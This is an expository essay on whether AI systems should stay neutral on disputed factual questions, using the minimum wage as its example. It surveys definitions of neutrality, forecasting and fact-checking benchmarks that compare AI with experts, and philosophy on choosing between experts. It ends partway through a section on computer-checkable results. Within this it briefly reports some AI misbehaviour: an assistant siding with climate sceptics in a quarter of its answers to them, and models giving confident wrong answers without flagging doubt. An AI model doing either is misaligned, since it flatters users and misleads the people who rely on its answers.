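# Should AI stay neutral on disputed facts once it is more reliable than human experts?

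## What AI neutrality on disputed facts means, and the two arguments for it

Epistemic neutrality in AI means setting out the positions and the evidence on a disputed factual question without saying which answer is best supported. Chatbot developers often want their systems to do this. The choice matters more as more people rely on chatbots. Half of US adults now use one, most commonly to search for information, according to Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*. The two usual arguments for neutrality are that the system may be wrong and that people ought to form their own beliefs. It is unclear how much of either argument would still hold if AI systems became more reliable than human experts.

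A disputed empirical question is one with a factual answer on which experts, or large parts of the public, disagree. For example: does a moderate rise in the minimum wage reduce employment? An AI could reply with a balanced account:

> Economists disagree about whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Some compare American states that raised it with states that did not, and find higher pay and no measurable loss of jobs. They think many employers have the power to hold wages down, so a higher minimum can raise pay without reducing employment, at least up to a point. Others reanalyze much the same data and find that employment falls, most clearly in restaurants. They think the findings of no job loss depend on how researchers count jobs and which workers they include.

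Or it could give a verdict, meaning a statement of which answer it finds best supported, here with a probability attached:

> Job losses are probably small, with about an 80% chance that they cancel less than two fifths of the pay gain. Most published studies support this. The estimate isn't higher mainly because a recent reanalysis finds clearer losses.

The 80% is only an illustration and doesn't come from a study. The two replies are based on real research, most of which they share. The economist Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, compared the 30 states that raised their minimum wage above the federal $7.25 after 2013 with the 20 that never did. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown about 7.7% more in the states that raised it. Restaurant employment had changed by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points either way, so the result is consistent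 with a loss of about 3%.

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed two earlier studies by Dube and his co-authors and reached the opposite conclusion. One of those studies divided employment by a population figure that tends to fall after a minimum wage rise, so a state that loses both jobs and people can appear to have lost no jobs. The study also counted only jobs paying between $4 below and $5 above the new minimum. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez changed these choices, they generally found significant job losses. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) estimates by eye that the typical loss in their tables is around 1%. Dube's comparison of the 30 states also counts jobs per resident, so the population objection applies to it too.

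The "two fifths" in the verdict comes from *Own-Wage Elasticity* (Dube and Zipperer, 2024). An own-wage elasticity is the percentage change in a group's employment divided by the percentage change in its average wage. The median across 72 published studies is −0.13, which means that if a higher minimum wage raises restaurant workers' average pay by 10%, about 1.3% of restaurant jobs disappear. Dube and Zipperer call any effect less negative than −0.4 small at most, and 71% of the published estimates meet that standard. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) computes a median of −0.02 for 27 state minimum-wage increases since 2010. However, these tallies come from one party to the dispute, and the collection of studies excludes any that did not also measure the effect on pay. It therefore omits a 2016 study by Meer and West that, on Dube and Zipperer's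 own reading, implies very large job losses.

Anyone giving a verdict must also settle what the question means. The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists at leading US universities, asked whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT wondered whether a 1% fall in employment should count as a yes or a no if wages doubled. His colleague Daron Acemoglu thought small increases had no large effect on jobs, but did not know what $15 would do. This is why the question includes the word "moderate" and the verdict states the size of the effect.

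### What neutrality excludes

*Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines reasonable pluralism as presenting all the reasonable viewpoints. Epistemic neutrality is roughly that practice applied to questions of fact. The paper distinguishes reasonable pluralism from refusal and avoidance. Refusal gives no answer. An AI that declines to discuss the minimum wage is not neutral in the sense used here, because it gives the reader no positions and no evidence. Avoidance gives a related fact that leaves the question open. For example, someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18.

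*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gives separate scores for whether an assistant takes a position and which position it takes. On climate change, every assistant except Google's Gemma consistently took positions, and these were close to the scientific consensus when the user had no stated identity. Gemma took no position in over two fifths of its answers to climate sceptics. xAI's Grok took positions with sceptics, but in about a quarter of those answers it sided with them outright. Neither withholding a position nor siding with the user gives a balanced account. The audit also shows that most assistants already give verdicts on at least one question where scientists largely agree and part of the public does not.

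Honest uncertainty also differs from neutrality, although the two can sound alike. If an AI weighs the studies and reports a 55% chance of job losses, it has given its judgment that the evidence barely favours one answer over the other. When an AI gives only a balanced account of both sides, the reader can't tell whether it puts the chance at 55% or 95%.

Two people can agree that a higher minimum wage eliminates 1% of low-wage jobs and still disagree about whether to raise it, because their values differ. One might favour the increase because the other 99% of workers earn more, while the other opposes it. An AI could stay neutral on what the government ought to do and still tell both of them what it thinks is most likely to happen to employment.

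### Equal approval, and neutrality by degrees

One way to measure neutrality is to ask the people who disagree. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that an AI's answer on a controversial topic should be approved by the same percentage of people on each side, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. The test is deliberately modest, because people judge only whether the answer fairly represents their view among others and need not prefer it to one they would write themselves.

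Stray reaches this definition after rejecting some simpler ones. An AI trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments whenever they might persuade. One told to state only facts could still mislead people through its choice of facts.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the idea a formal version. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) stand for the approval that two opposed groups give to response y when the prompt is x. Discard every response that some alternative beats with one group while doing at least as well with the other. The responses left over form the Pareto frontier, P(x). The neutral response y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

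y* = arg min |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

They then asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI responses on 20 political issues. Some of the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show how the two parts of the definition work together:

| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
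| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default response is as even as the balanced one, but both sides like it less, so on these averages it is not on the frontier. The balanced response was the neutral one on 60% of the issues.

It is unclear how far this applies to disputed facts. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values. On the minimum wage, they asked whether people support a $15 federal minimum but asked nothing about jobs. They suspect that most disputes of fact are really disputes about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They grant that approval is not the same as truth, but they expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would push the approved answer towards accuracy. They leave testing this to future work.

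Maximum equal approval also differs from epistemic neutrality because it allows an AI to take a side. A reply on the minimum wage could present both camps fairly, end with a verdict, and still win equal approval from each. Stray accepts that the approved answer may be very persuasive. He also doesn't want endless hedging on settled matters. He would find it tiresome for an AI to qualify the claim that the earth is round for everyone, though he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them.

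Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a fully neutral system. A position halfway between left and right is still a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human feedback carry biases, and because a model's output varies by chance, a particular answer may lean one way even if the model is even-handed on average. They therefore treat neutrality as something to approximate, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it comes in degrees. Of the eight techniques they propose, some apply to a single answer, such as labelling its bias, and others apply to a whole system or to the range of systems available.

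In the minimum wage reply, for example, whoever writes the balanced account has to decide whether to lead with Dube or with Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, whether to mention the median of −0.13, and whether to call a 1% loss "small". Each choice influences the reader a little. Fisher and colleagues also warn that giving positions equal space can make a weak one look as credible as a strong one.

### Reliability, deference and epistemic agency

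Reliability is how often a source is right on a given class of questions. An AI that correctly answers 90 out of 100 questions about American labour markets is 90% reliable on those questions, but might do much worse on nutrition. Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a set of claims an 80% chance, 80% of them turn out to be true. A forecaster can have one without much of the other. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very reliable.

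Epistemic deference means believing something because a source says so, beyond what one's own evidence supports. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the example of a patient who accepts a diagnosis because she recognises the doctor's expertise. The doctor is an epistemic authority for her, meaning a source so much better placed to judge the subject that she has reason to take its word. Lange thinks some AI systems already qualify as epistemic authorities. A reader who adopts the AI's 80% verdict on the minimum wage without looking at any of the studies defers to it in much the same way.

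Epistemic agency is the capacity to inquire, to assess reasons, and to form and revise beliefs. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) adds that the person should recognise the reasons as her own. A reader exercises this capacity when she works through Dube's comparison, notices that it counts jobs per resident, and lowers her confidence in it. The deferring reader might reach the same belief without doing any of this.

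### The two arguments

Fisher and colleagues mention both of the usual reasons for neutrality: it is difficult to know which viewpoint is best, and neutrality supports people's autonomy to make decisions. When applied to disputed facts, the first reason becomes the argument from fallibility, which is related to John Stuart Mill's defence of free discussion.

1. The AI's verdict on a disputed empirical question may be wrong. *(Mentions reliability.)*
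2. A stated verdict spreads the AI's error to the people who rely on it. *(Mentions error, but not how often it occurs.)*
3. People who read a balanced account will err less often than people who read the verdict, or will correct their errors sooner. *(The comparison of errors depends on reliability; the speed of correction is a separate matter.)*
4. So the AI should stay neutral.

Suppose a moderate rise in the minimum wage does destroy many jobs. The 80% verdict would then mislead most of the people who trust it, all in the same direction. Readers of the balanced account would probably disagree with each other, and those who were right could keep arguing with the rest.

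The argument from autonomy is shorter.

1. People have a claim to form their beliefs by their own judgement. *(Does not mention reliability.)*
2. An AI's verdict displaces that judgement. *(Does not mention reliability.)*
3. So the AI should stay neutral.

Versions of this argument appear in developers' written policies. One policy, quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) uses a good philosophy tutor as the model for an AI that preserves autonomy. The tutor's own opinion guides the choice of questions, but the tutor does not try to persuade the student of it. Churina and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, argue that a system that gives someone a verified conclusion, "however accurate", replaces that person's epistemic agency rather than supporting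 it.

Suppose an AI's reliability on questions like the minimum wage rises from 60% to 95%. People who simply adopt its verdicts will then be wrong 5% of the time instead of 40%. Readers of a balanced account would have to be right more than 95% of the time to err less. Otherwise, the case for neutrality has to rest on their correcting errors sooner. Greater reliability doesn't directly affect the argument from autonomy, because neither of its premises is about how often the AI is right. It could still have an indirect effect, because people have more reason to defer to a more reliable AI, and the more people defer, the more its verdicts replace their own judgement.

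## What it takes for an AI to be more reliable than human experts

The claim that an AI is more reliable than human experts does not specify which experts it beats or on what measure. An AI can beat the median expert and still lose to the best one. Even an AI that beats every individual expert can lose to a panel, because the members' separate mistakes partly cancel out when they pool their answers. To beat the expert consensus, an AI has to be right in cases where most of the field is wrong, and on a question like the minimum wage there may be no consensus. Experts who use AI are probably the hardest to beat, since they improve as the AI does.

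Suppose an AI and some labour economists forecast 100 of next year's job figures. Eighty are for states where nothing unusual is going on, and 20 are for states that have just rewritten their labour laws. Anyone may mark an answer as unsure. A year later the official figures show who was right. The numbers here are imaginary:

| | Right on the 80 ordinary questions | Right on the 20 unusual questions | Right in total | Wrong, and not marked unsure |
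| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 76 | 8 | 84 | 12 |
| Median economist | 62 | 12 | 74 | 11 |
| Best economist | 66 | 15 | 81 | 7 |
| Panel of economists | 70 | 16 | 86 | 4 |

The developer of this AI could truthfully advertise it as better than the best economist. But the panel answers more questions correctly in total, and even the median economist does better than the AI on the unusual questions. The AI also gives the most wrong answers without marking them unsure, so a reader who trusts every unmarked answer would pick up more false beliefs from it than from any other source in the table.

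The official figures provide an independent way to find out who was right. Mathematics has an especially reliable one, because a computer can check a proof. Most disputed empirical questions have none, so the evidence on AI reliability comes mainly from other kinds of question.

### Forecasting events

Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, has compared AI with skilled humans in this way since 2024. In its spring 2026 season, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, competed against ten bots on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. The bots were programs that take a language model through a series of research and forecasting steps. Metaculus chose the ten that had done best on a separate set of questions, so that luck against the professionals could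 not affect the selection. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said.

Each side's forecasts are then combined, usually by taking the median. If the bot team gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professionals gave it *p*, the bot team scores 100 × ln(*b*/*p*). A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column below converts the average score into something easier to picture:

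| Season | Bot team's average score | If the professionals gave the outcome 70%, the bots gave it about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports that the gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so a modest lead for either team would still fit the data, but a 20-point gap like the one a year earlier would not.

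The bots did worse in other comparisons from the same summer season. When Wilson ranked bots and professionals as individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. When he pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, their score fell to −12.08. The near-tie therefore applies only to a small group of carefully built systems. An ordinary chatbot may give a worse forecast, although Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

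AI has done better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. The forecasting company Preseen came third with its AI in the spring 2026 cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August, AI systems held first place and five of the top ten places in the summer cup. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported in October 2026, and it was the first time an AI had won the cup. De Neufville works with Preseen and has some reason to exaggerate the importance of these results, but he compares them to exhibition matches and does not think they show that AI equals the best human forecasters.

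A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. An earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that the superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, so lower is better. By July 2026 the gap had mostly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, built by Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters in overall accuracy (p = 0.41), and it ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

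The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, which it acknowledges gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects more strongly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its points are good. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. This objection applies less to the Metaculus comparison, because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season and could talk to each other. Good Judgment also wrote that the Metaculus professionals had won every season "by a large margin", but that doesn't describe either season in 2026.

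Its other main worry is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that it mostly repeated them. Good Judgment points out that nobody has established whether the newer systems do much more than copy. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but one decision chosen by an interested party is weak evidence about who forecasts better. Copying is a bigger problem for disputed questions. There is no market on whether the minimum wage destroys jobs, so an AI whose accuracy came from market prices would have nothing to copy.

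The minimum wage question is also conditional, unlike most of the questions in these contests. An ordinary question would be how many people will work in California's restaurants next year, while a conditional one would be how many will work there if the state raises its minimum wage. Alexander reports that about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to think the systems have improved but are still behind top superforecasters.

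Even a good conditional forecast may not tell people what they want to know, which is the causal effect of a decision. States might tend to raise their minimum wage when business is booming. An AI could then correctly predict that restaurant jobs will grow if California raises its minimum, even though the raise itself eliminates some jobs. Measuring the effect of the raise would mean comparing employment with it to employment without it, and nobody can observe both. The institute is trying to get around this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

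### Predicting what studies will find

Randomised trials provide a more realistic way to check answers to causal questions. Researchers decide by chance who gets a treatment, so a difference between the groups is probably an effect of the treatment. If an AI predicts the result before anyone publishes it, researchers can then measure how close the prediction was.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. They had the model respond to each version of a survey as typical Americans would, then took the difference between its responses to the versions as its prediction. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, which was as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. This is one of the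 clearer cases of AI at least matching people. But correlation only measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so a model that predicted every effect to be twice its true size would still have a perfect correlation of 1. That would be a serious failing on the minimum wage, where the dispute is largely about whether the job losses are small or large.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) measured the size of forecasting errors. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and asked for a best guess and a range for each effect. The models had no web access, and she used only papers whose results first appeared after a model's training data ended. She also asked models to report whether they recalled a result. They reported recalling none from the papers she used, but did report recalling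 results from some papers she had excluded because the findings were already public.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, equivalent to about 0.8 points on an IQ test. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers was much less accurate, with a median error of 0.082 standard deviations, or about 1.2 IQ points. No economists forecast the same results, so we don't know whether the model would beat them.

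The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of results fell inside the range. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, only 65.3% did, so its ranges were too narrow. Wider ranges tended to go with larger errors, so a reader could treat a wide range as a warning. This is one reason for AI to give verdicts with probabilities attached, at least on questions like these.

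It is doubtful how much of this applies to the minimum wage. Of the 39 papers Vivalt started with, 37 described randomised trials, whereas minimum wages are not randomly assigned to American states. She could use only results that closely matched a question in the original plan, and she suspects that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. A few papers also accounted for most of the squared error, so some forecasts were far off despite the good average.

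Dube and his critics disagree about the minimum wage largely because they chose different methods. An AI could predict both sets of results perfectly from each side's choice of method alone, and still be unable to tell which side was right.

### Consistency and warning signs

An average score can also hide failures on questions that look easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 simple prompts in 136 groups of four. The prompts in each group test the same skill with small changes. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times, and from those answers the paper calculates how often the model would get all four prompts in a group right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

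| Model | Right on a single try | Right sixteen times in a row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

People who tried one prompt from each group got 90.8% right, slightly less than any of these models. The comparison is rough, because Kelly and colleagues kept only groups where at least three of four people had solved that prompt, which favours the people, and chose prompts that earlier models had sometimes failed, which counts against the models. They also didn't ask anyone to answer sixteen times in a row, so the results show that models are inconsistent but not that people are more consistent.

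If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would answer a prompt correctly sixteen times in a row only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it gets a few prompts wrong nearly every time and almost never fails on the rest. This clustering improves overall reliability, but it also means that repeating a question often won't expose a mistake. Asking a different model may not help either. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. Errors that many systems share are called correlated errors.

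Most of the wrong answers (73%) come from misreading images, which has little to do with disputed facts, and the best models do better on text. A smaller group, 8% of wrong answers, is more worrying for disputed facts because the model solved a familiar version of the puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. An AI could make a similar mistake about the minimum wage by applying the usual finding for moderate increases to a very large one.

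Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models tend to struggle with different tasks. The people were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had much more trouble counting objects. This makes it risky to judge an AI as one would a person. We can usually trust a human expert who reasons well about hard problems to count correctly, but the same inference may fail for an AI.

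Readers could cope with a model's occasional errors if its answers flagged them. When Anthropic's models failed a prompt, their answers expressed doubt or offered an alternative 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether Anthropic's models give better warnings. If a model hedged on everything, readers could not tell which answers were wrong. Vivalt's ranges are better evidence, since she could compare their width with the size of the errors.

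### Political claims and the news

The results on political questions are much worse. Matthew DeVerna of Stanford and his colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. The models had to match PolitiFact's rating, choosing from six options that ranged from "True" to "Pants on Fire". According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random guessing would score about 0.17 if the six ratings were equally common.

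Extra reasoning raised scores by only 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others. The best score rose to 0.90 when the researchers gave the models summaries of the articles in which PolitiFact explained its ratings. The researchers conclude that the models' main problem is finding the right information. They may be right, but this improvement mostly shows that models can use a fact-check somebody else has already done, and a new or disputed claim may not have one.

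The six-point scale makes the task harder, because a model that rates a misleading claim "False" is marked wrong if PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False". The test also can't show that an AI is better than the fact-checkers, because it counts every disagreement with them as an error.

Forum AI, a firm that evaluates chatbots, had experts judge more than 12,000 answers about politics, economics and other news from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT scored 91.1% for accuracy and Gemini 75.4%, while Claude and Grok both scored below 60%. The error rate was 26% on questions that stay the same over time and 44% on breaking news. It was 27% on questions about the economy, prices and tariffs.

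These numbers are a good reason to check what a chatbot says about the news, but they don't show how it compares with human experts. Journalists or economists answering the same 3,000 questions would make errors too, and Forum AI did not measure how many. The published accounts of the two studies also don't identify which versions of the models were tested. The bots at Metaculus went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year, so results for older models may be a poor guide to current ones.

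### Where AI is ahead, level or untested

| Kind of question | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public events in the next few months | A team of professional forecasters | About level |
| The same | The best individual professionals | AI behind in summer 2026 |
| The same, in an open contest | Everyone who entered | AI won in September 2026 |
| Results of survey experiments | Human forecasters | AI level or ahead |
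| Results of economic trials | Simple statistical rules | AI ahead; not tested against economists |
| What will happen if a policy changes | Top superforecasters | AI probably behind |
| Effects of policies that nobody can randomise | Nobody | Not measured |
| Accuracy on political claims and news | Nobody | Many errors; no human error rate to compare |

The minimum wage's effect on jobs is a question of the second-to-last kind. AI systems may already be better than labour economists at estimating it, or they may be worse. The forecasting results make the first possibility more plausible than it was in 2025, but they can't settle the matter, because none of these tests had an answer key for that sort of question.

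## How anyone could know that an AI is right on a disputed question

A question usually stays in dispute because nobody can look up the answer. If Dube and his critics could check how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, they would have stopped arguing. Anyone who trusts an AI's answer to that question therefore has to rely largely on the AI's record on other questions, whose answers could be checked.

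### Extending a track record

The inference from settled questions to a disputed one has three steps:

1. The AI was right on 95% of the settled questions that people tested it on.
2. The disputed question resembles those questions in whatever determines how often the AI is right.
3. So the AI's verdict on the disputed question has about a 95% chance of being right.

Testing supports only step 1. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions about labour markets, of which 900 are settled and 100 are disputed. It gets 855 of the settled ones right, or 95%. It might be right on 90 of the disputed ones or on only 45, and its measured record would be the same. The lower number is plausible because disputed questions are often the ones where the evidence was too thin or too mixed for experts to agree, and an AI that learns from the same evidence may struggle for the same reason.

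Step 2 fails if the disputed question is of a different kind. For example, skill at forecasting restaurant employment may not carry over to estimating how much a minimum wage rise contributed to a change in that employment.

Political skew in the training data can also make a model's record on checkable questions a poor guide to its reliability on disputed ones. If one camp in the minimum wage dispute writes much more than the other, a model that learns from their text may lean towards that camp. Its record on chemistry or football results wouldn't reveal the lean, because those subjects have no such camps. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google and Google DeepMind, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have sometimes found political bias in models' answers, even though developers train most models to be cautious and neutral.

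Another weakness is the lack of feedback. A forecaster who gets next month's job figures wrong soon finds out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that where a program can't check the answers, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or other models. If the raters share a mistaken view of the minimum wage, training rewards the AI for repeating it, and no later event exposes the mistake.

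It is safer to infer that an AI is right on a disputed question if its record comes from questions that were open when it answered them and were settled later. Vivalt's test of economic forecasts used such questions. But the disputes that researchers settle are probably easier than the ones that last for decades.

### How a novice can choose between experts

People faced this problem with human experts long before AI. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't judge a subject herself could reasonably trust one expert over a rival. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

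A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, which a skilled debater can produce without knowing the subject. When an AI gives smooth replies, they are almost no evidence that it is right. Marchal and colleagues point out that models sound coherent and authoritative even when they make things up. A chatbot can also write an equally polished case for either side of the minimum wage dispute.

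Agreement from other experts counts only to the extent that they are independent, which Goldman shows with probabilities. Let H be the claim that a moderate rise in the minimum wage costs few jobs. Let X and Y stand for two advisers each accepting H. Their agreement supports H to the extent that it is likelier if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

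The last fraction measures what the second adviser adds. If Y always copies X, Y will agree whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose a reader thinks a disputed claim is 50% likely to be true, and an AI that is right 80% of the time tells her it is true. She should now think it 80% likely. If a second, equally accurate AI independently agrees, she should move to 94%. But if the second AI learned from much the same text, it might agree with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Its agreement should then move her only to 86%.

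AI systems are often far from independent of one another. Most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same version of one puzzle. Comparing an AI's answer with human experts' answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. An AI is trained on economists' papers, and an economist who consulted the AI before making up her mind adds less independent evidence than one who didn't.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot earns no salary, but its developer might gain or lose from its answers, for example on whether chatbots harm teenagers. On the minimum wage, a developer might care mostly about not angering either side. Users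 can easily find out who owns a chatbot, but not how the owner trained it. Goldman thinks a bias that runs through a whole field matters more than money, partly because it is harder for a novice to detect and the other experts she might consult would share it.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can assess it today, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe can check by looking up. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person knows something, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine out of thousands.

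Goldman notes that a juror can't collect the track records of the expert witnesses she hears. AI is easier to assess in this respect, because a tester can ask it thousands of questions and keep every answer. However, developers replace models every few months, so a long record may belong to a system that people no longer use. The minimum wage question also can't be settled by looking on a particular day, as an eclipse prediction can.

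*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but doubts that judging the experts instead will reliably give them better justified beliefs. Goldman himself calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

### When experts mark the test

One way to judge experts is by their degrees and professional licences. Goldman observes that these ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. Many tests of AI also measure agreement, because the testers use expert opinion as the answer key. Like the PolitiFact test, they can't show that an AI is more reliable than the experts.

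In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the expert consensus is right on 85. One AI gets those 85 right and also 10 of the 15 that the experts get wrong, for a total of 95. Another AI repeats the consensus.

| | Actually right | Score when the consensus is the answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More reliable AI | 95 | 90 |
| AI that repeats the consensus | 85 | 100 |

If a test is graded against experts' answers, an AI that is more reliable than the experts loses a mark each time it corrects them. A developer who trained models to do well on this test would be training them to repeat the experts' mistakes.

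In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested eight chatbots on 30 topics in 15 countries, such as Romania's healthcare system and political corruption in Spain. One group of experts wrote or checked a short reference paragraph on each topic. A separate group used those paragraphs for orientation and scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone. Average accuracy scores ranged from about 3.75 in the lowest-scoring countries to 4.38 in Brazil and Egypt.

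This is a sensible way to find out whether free chatbots serve the public well, which was the study's purpose. The experts noticed, for instance, that the chatbots described how Romania's hospitals are organised but largely left out the fires and infection scandals that dominate coverage there. But the scores can't show whether any chatbot knew more than the experts. Some evaluators also scored the experts' own paragraphs, but the study reports only the chatbots' scores. Even with a full comparison, experts would still have had to decide whether a chatbot that contradicted them was right.

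How much this matters depends on how often experts are wrong. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts making judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be right than novices, and are prone to much the same biases. That can't be true of everything experts do, since doctors are better than their patients at choosing medicines. It is more plausible where the evidence is thin, as it is on many disputed questions.

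Experts can be wrong together even in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress on it. Anyone who had tested an AI on the conjecture in 2025, using expert opinion as the answer key, would probably have marked the right answer wrong. Mathematicians changed their minds because the AI produced an argument they could check.

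### Results that a computer can check

Two results from late 2026 show how an AI can establish something surprising without anyone having to trust it. One concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables, each condition involving at most three of them. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a quadrillion when *n* is 50.

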